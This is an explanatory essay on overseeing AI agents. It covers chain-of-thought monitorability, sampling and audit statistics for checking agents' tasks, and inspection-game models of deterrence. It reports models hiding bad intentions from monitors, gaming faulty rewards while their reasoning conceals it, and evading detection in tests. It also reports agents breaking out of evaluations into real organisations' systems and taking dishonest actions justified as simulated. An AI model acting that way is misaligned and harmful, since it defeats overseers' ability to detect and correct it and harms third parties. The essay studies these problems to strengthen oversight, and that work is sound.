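GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. One reason is that Astra uses fewer tokens to reason, which *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, notes leaves a monitor with less evidence. But shorter reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding Astra less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor also sees the model's actions.

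Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture and direct pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this because the drop was larger than the earlier trend suggested and Astra reportedly uses a small amount of recurrent depth. The commentary also cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about half an hour without writing any reasoning, though the institute warned that some test problems may have been in Astra's training data. If Korbak is right, developers will have to hold back more capability with each generation to keep the reasoning readable.

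OpenAI is also spending more on monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says it now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". These monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and Korbak says they still work reliably. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to try.

For the invented firm, the value of readable reasoning depends on how much it raises d. At a d of 0.9, the monitor prevents $45,000 of harm a day. If a less readable agent reduced d to 0.5, the monitor would prevent only $25,000. The firm could therefore pay up to $20,000 a day for the readable agent, or $2 on each of its 10,000 tasks. That is roughly what an agent's work on a whole task cost in the office-work study. But if the monitor could reach a d of 0.85 by seeing only the agent's actions, readable reasoning would be worth only 25 cents a task.

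The firm cannot keep an agent's reasoning readable on its own, because the developer decides how the model reasons. Davies and Bearman suggest that each developer may hesitate to preserve monitorability without assurance that its competitors will do the same. They want developers to publish regular measurements of monitorability, which would also make a decline embarrassing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some, but not all, of the five indicators that Davies and Bearman propose. Embarrassment is not always enough of a deterrent, since OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway.

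### When readability comes free

Training a model to give better answers sometimes makes its reasoning more monitorable as a side effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied when this happens in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 800 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They trained different copies on different material, then used a larger model as the monitor, mostly on questions with hints.

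The table gives the average gain in the monitorability score for the two models on science, code and general questions. The first column of gains compares the starting model with its best point in the first 300 steps. The second compares that best point with later training.

| Training material | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (tasks with explicit constraints to satisfy) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
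| Mathematics, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same mixture without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early, though measuring a period's gain at its best point somewhat overstates it. The improvement also depended on the training material. When Qwen3-4B was trained only on science, it became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

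Instruction-following practice helped even when it came last. After 600 steps on the other material, 600 steps of this practice raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the DeepSeek model's from 0.42 to 0.57. But adding it at the end doubled the total amount of training.

The correlation between better answers and more monitorable reasoning was weak, and its sign varied across models and subjects. Gains in monitorability came with a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, but the answers did not become more dependent on the reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt may be more likely to mention a hint in it, so some of the gain may not carry over to an agent's ordinary work.

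### When the reasoning is needed and still leaves things out

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning should be most informative on hard tasks, where the model has to write it down. But Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder questions. Bürger and colleagues tested Korbak's argument directly.

In their main example, Qwen3-8B read a patient's details and chose among ten thyroid diagnoses. Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain of thought. In these cases it could not have settled on the answer first and justified it afterwards. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right, sampling up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version. This gives a lower bound on the fact's influence:

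minimum share of correct answers influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the fact

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The fact should then appear as a reason in a monitorable chain of thought at least a fifth of the time.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either to justify the answer. A language model made these judgments and agreed with the researchers' labels about 93% to 95% of the time.

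Bürger and colleagues also inserted each fact only when the model had settled on its answer. This produced just 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The facts must therefore have had most of their effect earlier, by changing the written reasoning without appearing in it.

These results limit the argument from necessity without refuting it. A model may need its chain of thought for the task as a whole but not for the particular influence a monitor is looking for. Anthropic similarly says that a topic missing from Mythos Preview's reasoning can still affect what the model does, but that the model is probably not working through a long sequence of steps about it. A slight bias towards one diagnosis doesn't need such steps, but a complicated plan to sabotage a project probably does. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work in cases like the sabotage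 plan, but they have not tested it.

The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, but still took about 3,000 hours on one type of graphics processor and 2,000 on a newer type. Assuming rates of $2 and $5 an hour respectively, the computing cost about $16,000. Running the same experiments on a leading model would cost far more, which helps explain the appeal of cheap measures such as legibility scores.

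### Rewarding clean-looking reasoning

A developer may penalise a model during training when a monitor finds talk of cheating in its chain of thought. The model can then avoid the penalty by cheating less, or by cheating as before without mentioning it. In the second case, the misconduct continues but the monitor can no longer detect it. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties can teach models to hide bad intentions without changing what they do.

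To keep the chain of thought informative, a developer has to give up grading it, which is a potentially valuable training signal. Korbak and colleagues accept that grading the reasoning might make some models behave better, and say that a large improvement could justify a small loss of monitorability.

Reasoning can become uninformative even if nobody grades it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied the effect of rewarding the wrong result on three tasks: answering within a word limit, scoring two equally good responses, and writing code. For each task, they trained one copy of a model with the correct reward and another with a faulty one. The faulty rewards favoured answers that exceeded the word limit, higher scores for Gemini's responses than for Claude's, and code that passed some tests but failed others.

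Across three models, the copies trained with faulty rewards misbehaved 87% of the time by the end of training, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the misbehaviour. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, even though the answer could be three times too long. Using a stronger monitor raised the monitorability score by only about 0.1, because much of the text contained no useful evidence.

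Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had a language model compare answers from the first training run with their rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again with this description in half of its prompts, so that it learned to discuss the reward in its reasoning.

| Average across models and tasks | First training run | Second run, with the description |
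|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour by the copies with faulty rewards | 87% | 79% |
| Share of misbehaviour the monitor flagged | 18% | 85% |
| Monitorability score for detecting misbehaviour | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Monitorability score for detecting a faulty reward | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The remedy made misbehaviour much easier to see but only slightly less common. It also required a second training run, and on the response-scoring task it caused more false alarms about models with the correct reward. The faulty rewards were extreme because they always favoured the wrong behaviour. A developer's real training mix contains many sound tasks alongside faulty ones like those Anthropic's review found.

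### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both try not to grade the chain of thought, but in 2026 each disclosed that it had accidentally done so. At Anthropic, an error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and some science and mathematics. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not know whether it changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The company traced the problem to several misconfigurations and added safeguards during its month-long freeze on changes to training environments.

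Some of the language models that OpenAI used to grade answers in training could also read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of this error, which affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grades, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also described experiments that graded the reasoning, mostly on a larger scale than in the accident, and did not find substantial changes in the properties it measured.

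Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, mostly agrees with OpenAI but says the evidence doesn't rule out a narrow change. If the model mentioned a hidden goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 episodes in a million. But training is so extensive that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its monitorability score could stay the same because it comes from other kinds of tasks. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

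It also suggests that other pressures may matter more. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning. When training rewards polished answers, the reasoning may become more polished too, because the same network writes both.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that someone could have noticed Anthropic's error, which affected 8% of episodes, in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check against such accidents would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. The chance that at least one of them shows the 8% error is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. But an earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training, and 100 random examples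 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

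## What a sample of the work can show

The arithmetic behind those 100 random examples also determines what the invented firm can learn by inspecting a few of its 10,000 daily tasks. We assume for now that an agent is equally likely to do bad work whether or not anyone inspects the work.

### How many clean inspections it takes

An inspector who opens one task at random catches a fault with probability qd, because the task must be bad and the inspector must recognise it. The chance that n inspections all catch nothing is (1 − qd)ⁿ, which gives:

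chance of catching at least one bad task = 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

With the firm's q of 0.1% and d of 0.9, 100 inspections cost $2,000 and have a 9% chance of catching at least one bad task. Increasing the sample to 1,000 inspections raises the cost to $20,000 and the chance to 59%.

In practice the firm doesn't know q and has to work backwards from what the inspections found. Suppose that n inspections found nothing and that inspectors never miss a fault. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which:

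(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%. If inspectors catch only a fraction d of faults, the limit rises to 3/(nd).

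The table shows how many clean inspections the firm needs to rule out a given rate at 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out | d = 1 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 66 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 33,285 | 59,914 |

For a rate of 0.1%, perfect inspectors need 2,995 clean results and the firm's inspectors need 3,328, at a cost of $66,560. The firm's inspectors would also flag about 40 good tasks, and someone would have to clear each of these before calling the sample clean. Bad tasks do $50,000 of harm a day, which is less than the inspections cost, so the firm would not buy this much inspection daily. If the rate holds steady for a month, the firm can spread the inspections over that month, at about 111 a day.

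*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same calculation to reviews of AI tests. Ruling out a 5% rate of violations takes about 75 transcripts if human reviewers catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if automated scanners catch half. The paper concludes that ruling out very low rates requires an extremely large sample.

Even good work often produces a sample with at least one bad task. If the true rate of bad tasks is 0.05%, half of what the firm wants to rule out, 2,995 perfect inspections will find at least one 78% of the time. One bad task in the sample raises the upper limit on the true rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A firm that wants to allow for one bad task should therefore plan on about 4,740 inspections from the start.

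Whoever inspects the work should not just discard a failed sample and draw another. If the true error rate is 0.1% and each new sample has a 5% chance of being clean, ten samples have a 40% chance of including at least one clean one. Starting again makes sense only after a repair that may have changed the error rate.

A properly planned limit can also be wrong. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a scheduler that chose at random had an exact success rate of 1 in 70, or 1.43%, on one kind of task, but it failed all 256 trials, which had a 2.5% chance of happening. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its success rate at 1.17%, below the true rate. Resampling the results to estimate the uncertainty was even more misleading, because the trials contained no successes to resample and the resulting range had zero width.

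### How auditors sample

Financial auditors have long relied on samples like these. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, dates from 1983. Its international counterpart, ISA 530, has national editions such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025).

An auditor who tests a control first chooses a tolerable rate, the highest rate of violations the auditor would accept without trusting the control less. The control might be a rule that a manager must approve every payment. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and a sample of 60 payments with no violations is enough to support it, compared with 59 in the table above. If the sample contains two or more violations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a rate above 5% is too high.

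Sampling risk is the possibility that the sample leads to a different conclusion than examining everything would. A larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk is the possibility of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as using an unsuitable test or failing to recognise an error in a document the auditor has read. For the firm, n determines the sampling risk, while the nonsampling risk depends mostly on d.

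The PCAOB's view that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible is too optimistic for AI monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on two break-ins from its cybersecurity tests, the monitor flagged about half of the agent's actions in one and about 1% in the other. If d is near zero for some kind of fault, even inspecting every task will not reveal it.

Auditors looking for something very rare, such as fraud, can use discovery sampling, which aims to include at least one example if the rate is as high as they fear. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example in which 1% of 500 records, or five, contain errors. A sample of 225 then has a 95% chance of including at least one of the five. The table above gives 299 for a 1% rate because its formula ignores the size of the population. A smaller sample is enough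 here because, with only 500 records, each error-free record the auditor reads makes the remaining ones noticeably more likely to contain an error.

Population size has little effect on the sample needed when the sample is a small share of the population. If exactly ten of a firm's 10,000 tasks on one day are bad, a sample of about 2,590 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With a million tasks and the same rate of bad ones, the sample needed for that chance is close to 2,995. A firm with a hundred times as much work needs only slightly more inspection to support the same claim about its rate.

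### Dividing the work and weighting it by value

Auditors can often learn more from a sample by dividing the population into groups of similar items, called strata, and sampling each separately. IAASA gives the example of an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. An auditor can concentrate on those items but can't use the results to draw conclusions about the rest, which need their own sample unless the amounts are too small to matter.

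Anthropic used a similar method to study the training of Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or dishonest actions and justified them on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers sampled episodes from different families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. They estimated that about 0.025% of all episodes, or one in 4,000, showed this behaviour. It was concentrated in tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and in some of those tasks the rate was about 0.65% early in training. A simple random sample of all episodes would need about 12,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one example, while a sample from those tasks early in training would need about 460.

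In monetary unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars and examines the items that contain them, so items with larger dollar values are more likely to be examined. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) still covers this method.

Suppose 100 of the firm's tasks change payment records and put $50,000 each at stake, while the other 9,900 put $100 each at stake. A random sample of 200 tasks would include about two of the payment tasks. To sample by value instead, the firm could select every 29,950th dollar of the $5.99 million total, which gives 200 dollars, and inspect the tasks they belong to. Each payment task has more than $29,950 at stake, so the sample includes all 100, along with about 33 others. If inspectors who miss nothing find no faults in these 133 tasks, the firm can be 95% confident that bad tasks put less than about $90,000 at risk, which is three times the sampling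 interval.

### Which assumptions carry over to agents

Random selection, as used in auditing, is easy to apply to AI work because a computer already has a list of the tasks and can choose among them with a random number generator. IAASA advises against selecting a block of consecutive items, because neighbouring items tend to be similar. Reading all of Monday morning's tasks as the sample would be a mistake for the same reason.

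Firms also need some inspections that don't depend on suspicion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes regular checks of whether people at an AI developer still understand the research its AI systems do. Auditors would have wide discretion over what to examine, but would choose some cases at random or by sampling across the organisation's units. Without the random portion, a rise in the faults found might only mean the auditors had become better at choosing suspicious cases.

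Two of the auditors' rules about missing records are useful for checking agents' work. Under ISA 530, a selected item counts as an error if the auditor cannot check it, perhaps because the documents are lost, and no other suitable test is possible. A firm should likewise count a task with no trace as bad unless it can check the work some other way. Auditors must also gather evidence that the list they sample from is complete. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot find unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a sample of logged tasks will not include tasks done by an agent run outside the logging system.

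Factories and auditors sometimes use acceptance sampling, in which they check a few items to decide whether to accept a whole batch. GAO cautions that this method assumes a continuous stream of similar items, such as ball bearings. That assumption fits an AI agent's work less well, because the work can change overnight when the developer updates the model, the firm edits the agent's instructions or users bring a new kind of task.

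A change like this is especially damaging when all the agents share one model. At 10,000 tasks a day, ten bad tasks every day and 3,650 bad tasks on a single day both average 0.1% over the year. Suppose the firm inspects 100 tasks a day with perfect detection, and all the bad tasks come on the last day of the year. The firm will have 36,400 clean inspections, which seem to support a rate below 0.008%, just before a day when more than a third of its tasks are bad.

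The inspections were right about the 364 days they covered, but it was a mistake to apply the result to a day when the agents met something new. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical guarantees for agents' multi-step tasks depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

A shared flaw does make the bad day easy to notice, because 100 inspections would almost certainly find it. One example may also be enough to find the other errors. When errors share a feature, such as a location or time period, ISA 530 suggests that auditors may identify every item with that feature and check those too. A firm that has kept its traces can do this by computer.

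Repeated tests of the same task are not fully independent. Suppose a developer runs an agent 30 times on each of 100 tasks and sees no misconduct. Applying the 3/n rule to all 3,000 runs seems to rule out a misconduct rate above 0.1%. But if the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the developer has only 100 separate observations, and the limit is 3%. Real repeats are usually partly independent, so the limit falls between these two figures.

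*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. In neither case can the attempts be counted as independent trials. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even less informative, since it could come from ten trials or ten thousand, or be a small rate rounded down.

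AS 2315 also allows auditors to accept more sampling risk when other checks cover the same errors:

allowable risk for the sample = overall allowable risk ÷ (chance that controls miss the error × chance that other tests miss it)

This version assumes that nothing besides the checks makes an error unlikely. If the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5%, the controls miss half of the errors and the other tests miss 30%, the sample can have a 33% risk of missing an error. With perfect inspectors, the firm would then need 1,099 clean inspections instead of 2,995. But multiplying the chances assumes that the checks fail independently, so the smaller sample would not be justified if the same model wrote the code, the tests and the review.

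Weighting by value is also less reliable for agents. An invoice for $100 cannot overstate a debt by more than $100, but an agent doing a $100 task might delete a database. The firm has to estimate the most damage each task could do, which depends on what the agent can access as well as on its instructions.

Agents can also fail in ways nobody has thought to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used a language model to find failures in 5,001 agent sessions, and those failures fell into 538 categories. Even a long record of failures does not show that every category has been found. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a new category by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 50 categories had each appeared exactly once in 5,000 failures,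 the next failure would have about a 1% chance of being a new kind.

The usual upper limit on this chance is valid only if the evaluator decides in advance how many sessions to examine. The paper develops a limit that evaluators can check after every session, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. In about 97% of tests of up to 3,000 sessions, the limit held at every point.

### Sampling actions or whole tasks

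An inspector can sample whole tasks or the individual actions within them. A monitor that reads a random 25% of actions will see at least one action in 94% of ten-action tasks, but one action may reveal nothing about a plan that the agent spreads over several. Opening a customer file and sending a message to an outside address might each be part of the job, so a reader may need to see both to realise that the agent sent the file to a stranger.

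The table compares two ways to read a quarter of the work, assuming that the monitor sees each sampled action without the earlier history and always recognises a fault once it has read the necessary actions.

| What a reader must see to recognise the fault | Reading 25% of actions | Reading 25% of tasks in full |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four actions | 68% | 25% |
| One particular action | 25% | 25% |
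| Two particular actions together | 6% | 25% |
| Four particular actions together | 0.4% | 25% |

Sampling individual actions is better for catching faults that leave several separate clues, while sampling whole tasks is better for faults that show only across a sequence of actions. A firm worried about both could do some of each. Including the history with each sampled action, as Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor does, makes sequences easier to recognise but costs more.

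Even reading everything does not guarantee a high d. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor that checked every action caught 81.5% of unsafe runs, while a version that made about 71% fewer checks caught 72.8%.

The choice of unit also changes what a clean result means. If 3,000 randomly chosen actions are all clean, the firm can rule out a fault rate above 0.1% of actions. There could still be faults in as many as 1% of tasks if each task has ten actions, or almost 5% if each has fifty. A firm that wants to make a claim about tasks should therefore use the task as its unit.

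### A handful of bad runs among 141,006

A sample can easily miss rare, severe events, as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic looked for similar events in 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, though not all of them had it, and identified three incidents the next day.

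In each incident, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It went on to break into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident had happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one evaluation attacked the same company. That is about one bad run in 23,500. Anthropic usually reviews only a sample. To see what that could have found here, suppose it had read a random 0.2% of the runs, the lowest rate at which its prompt-reading monitor sampled internal tool use in April.

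For a random share of a fixed collection, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on spot-checking AI computations, gives a convenient approximation. With k bad items and an audit rate a, it is:

chance of including at least one bad item ≈ 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

The sample would have had a 1.2% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs. If each incident had been a single run, the chance would have been 1 − 0.998³, or 0.6%. The sample would have contained 282 runs. If all of them were clean, the 3/n rule would have ruled out only a bad-run rate above about 1.1%, so there could still have been as many as 1,500 bad runs.

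Anthropic would have had to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. It could also have missed the attack by reading only part of each run. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic says that in one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 first discovered the real company's system at action 1,816, so a reader who stopped before then would have missed the break-in.

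Searching every run avoids sampling risk, but only for the runs on the list, and an auditor would call a list with runs missing an incomplete population. Anthropic's first scan used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven bad runs.

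Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations outside cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. At the invented firm's monitor price of ten cents per transcript, reviewing the flagged transcripts would cost $920,000, while reviewing all 481 million would cost about $48 million. The real cost may be very different, since some of these runs were much longer than an ordinary task.

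The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, the kind of common feature that auditors should look for under ISA 530. If Anthropic had noticed this after the first incident, it could have searched that partner's evaluations first.

The larger search is more reassuring the higher d is, because the number of transcripts it covered does not show how many incidents it missed. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that d is high. A search that caught 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only a d below 47%. Anthropic also knew what these four incidents looked like before it began the larger search, so d could be lower for unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

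## How random checks deter bad work

The sampling calculations use a fixed bad-task rate, but the risk of discovery may lower it. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) analyses crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, so both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment affect the decision.

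### When a shortcut stops paying

In game theory, an inspection game is a contest between a rule-breaker and a checker with limited resources. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the subject from arms control in the 1960s to auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut, such as inventing figures instead of reading the bills. The agent gains g if nobody catches the shortcut and loses L instead if an inspection does. That happens with probability ad, because the firm must choose that task and the inspector must recognise the fault. If honest work counts as zero, the shortcut is worth on average:

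(1 − ad) × g − ad × L

The shortcut doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

a × d ≥ g ÷ (g + L)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state that might break an arms-control treaty. The table applies that condition to the invented firm, with g = 1 and d = 0.9.

| Penalty L, as a multiple of the gain | Audit rate needed | Inspections a day | Daily cost at $20 each |
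|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.1% | 111 | $2,200 |
| 9 | 11% | 1,111 | $22,200 |
| 1 | 56% | 5,556 | $111,000 |
| 0.1 | No rate is enough | – | – |

In the last row, the shortcut still yields a small net gain even if the firm inspects every task, because inspectors miss one bad task in ten and the gain from that one is larger than the tiny penalties for the other nine combined.

Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 lets the firm inspect a tenth as much for the same deterrence. Becker notes, however, that people with judicial experience generally think that changing the probability of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment. Inspecting less also gives the firm less information. Ruling out a 0.1% fault rate takes a month at 111 inspections a day, compared with three days at 1,111.

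False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest agent may suffer the penalty too. If the firm punishes every flagged task, the condition becomes:

a ≥ g ÷ (d × (g + L) − f × L)

With L at 9, the firm's false-alarm rate of 1.2% raises the required audit rate only from 11.1% to 11.2%. If inspectors wrongly flagged half of all good tasks, the required rate would double to 22%.

The gain from a shortcut also depends on what the agent could have achieved honestly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models people who can either earn a good score or fake one. In its example, getting a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and getting caught faking is worth −1. Earning a credential costs the applicant 0.6, while faking a statement of assets costs 0.2. Faking saves 0.4 but risks a drop of 2, from 1 to −1, so it is the better choice until the chance of detection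 reaches 20%. If the credential cost only 0.4, a 10% chance would be enough to deter faking. Similarly, a firm can reduce the inspection it needs by making honesty less of a disadvantage, for instance by not counting it as a complete failure when an agent reports that it couldn't read the bills.

### Why some bad work persists

An 11% audit rate deters shortcuts only while the firm maintains it. Once the shortcuts stop, inspectors find nothing, and the firm is tempted to cut audits to save money.

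One inspection costs c. It prevents harm h if the task is bad and the inspector recognises this, so on average it saves q × d × h. At the firm's bad-task rate of 0.1%, that is $4.50 for a $20 inspection. A firm that judges each inspection by what it catches will therefore stop inspecting. If the agent takes its shortcuts deliberately, it then takes more of them, until inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The two sides balance when an inspection saves exactly what it costs:

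q = c ÷ (d × h) = 20 ÷ (0.9 × 5,000) = 0.44%

This balance is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. When L is 9, the firm inspects 11% of tasks, which gives honest work and shortcuts the same expected payoff for the agent. The agent takes shortcuts in 0.44% of tasks, or 44 a day, which gives inspecting and not inspecting the same expected payoff for the firm.

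The penalty, L, does not appear in the formula for q. If the firm raises L, the agent at first takes fewer shortcuts, so inspections catch less and the firm cuts back on them. It keeps cutting until shortcuts are again just worth the risk. A heavier penalty therefore reduces how often the firm inspects but not how often the agent takes shortcuts.

The next table shows what this costs the firm, assuming every bad task is a deliberate shortcut. The last two rows show what happens if the firm sets its audit rate in advance at just above the required level and keeps to it.

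| | Inspections a day | Bad tasks a day | Cost of inspections | Harm from uncaught tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, L = 9 | 1,111 | 44 | $22,200 | $200,000 | $222,200 |
| No commitment, L = 99 | 111 | 44 | $2,200 | $220,000 | $222,200 |
| Commitment, L = 9 | 1,111 | 0 | $22,200 | $0 | $22,200 |
| Commitment, L = 99 | 111 | 0 | $2,200 | $0 | $2,200 |

If the firm can't commit to an inspection rate, it gains nothing from the heavier penalty, because extra harm cancels out what it saves on inspections. Cheaper inspection does help. The ten-cent monitor costs about 34 cents a task once people have checked its false alarms. At that price, the share of bad tasks at the balance falls from 0.44% to about 0.008%, or less than one bad task a day.

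Penalties work differently when the inspector keeps the money. Avenhaus analyses ticket checks on public transport, where passengers either buy a ticket or risk a fine that goes to the transport company. In equilibrium:

share of passengers checked = fare ÷ fine

share of passengers without a ticket = cost of one check ÷ fine

In an invented example where the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 1.7% of passengers travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both rates. Evasion falls here because fines pay for the inspections, but a firm earns nothing by penalising an AI agent.

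The model also predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of inspectors. In Munich, where the share of passengers checked was close to what the formula gives, the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines brought in only about half of what inspectors cost. Checks deter less than the formula implies when people can see them coming, and Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. Avenhaus also suggests that inspectors took too little account of when and how often people travel.

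### Keeping to an audit rate

With L at 9, the firm makes the same number of inspections with or without commitment. Commitment eliminates the 44 shortcuts because the agent can no longer count on the firm to relax when inspections find nothing. Avenhaus calls this inspector leadership, where the inspector credibly announces a strategy before the other side chooses. In his arms-control version, the inspector always checks but decides how sensitive the test should be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. The inspector does best by announcing the least sensitive test at which the inspected state no longer gains from a violation, and the state then complies.

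The announcement is hard to make credible. A manager who has paid for 1,111 clean inspections a day for a year will find it hard to defend the budget, even though the inspections may be why the work is clean. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also assume commitment, which they think fits settings where an institution publishes its audit criteria or the law requires checks. A firm could write its audit rate into customer contracts, choose tasks with a random number generator, and give inspectors a budget that doesn't depend on how much they catch. It also has to ensure that inspectors really look, which the next section discusses.

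Even a credible audit rate will not stop every shortcut. When people differ in how much they lose if caught, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best single audit rate deters some of them and tolerates the rest, so some remaining misconduct doesn't mean the audits have failed. They also find that inspecting more than is needed to deter cheating makes things worse overall, because the extra checks still produce false accusations. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of those accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while someone who counts everyone's losses prefers milder penalties and more checks.

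Deterrence also doesn't prevent faults that the agent did not choose. If the firm's usual ten bad tasks a day are honest mistakes, an 11% audit rate catches one of them on average, and the other nine still do $45,000 of harm.

### Which reports to verify

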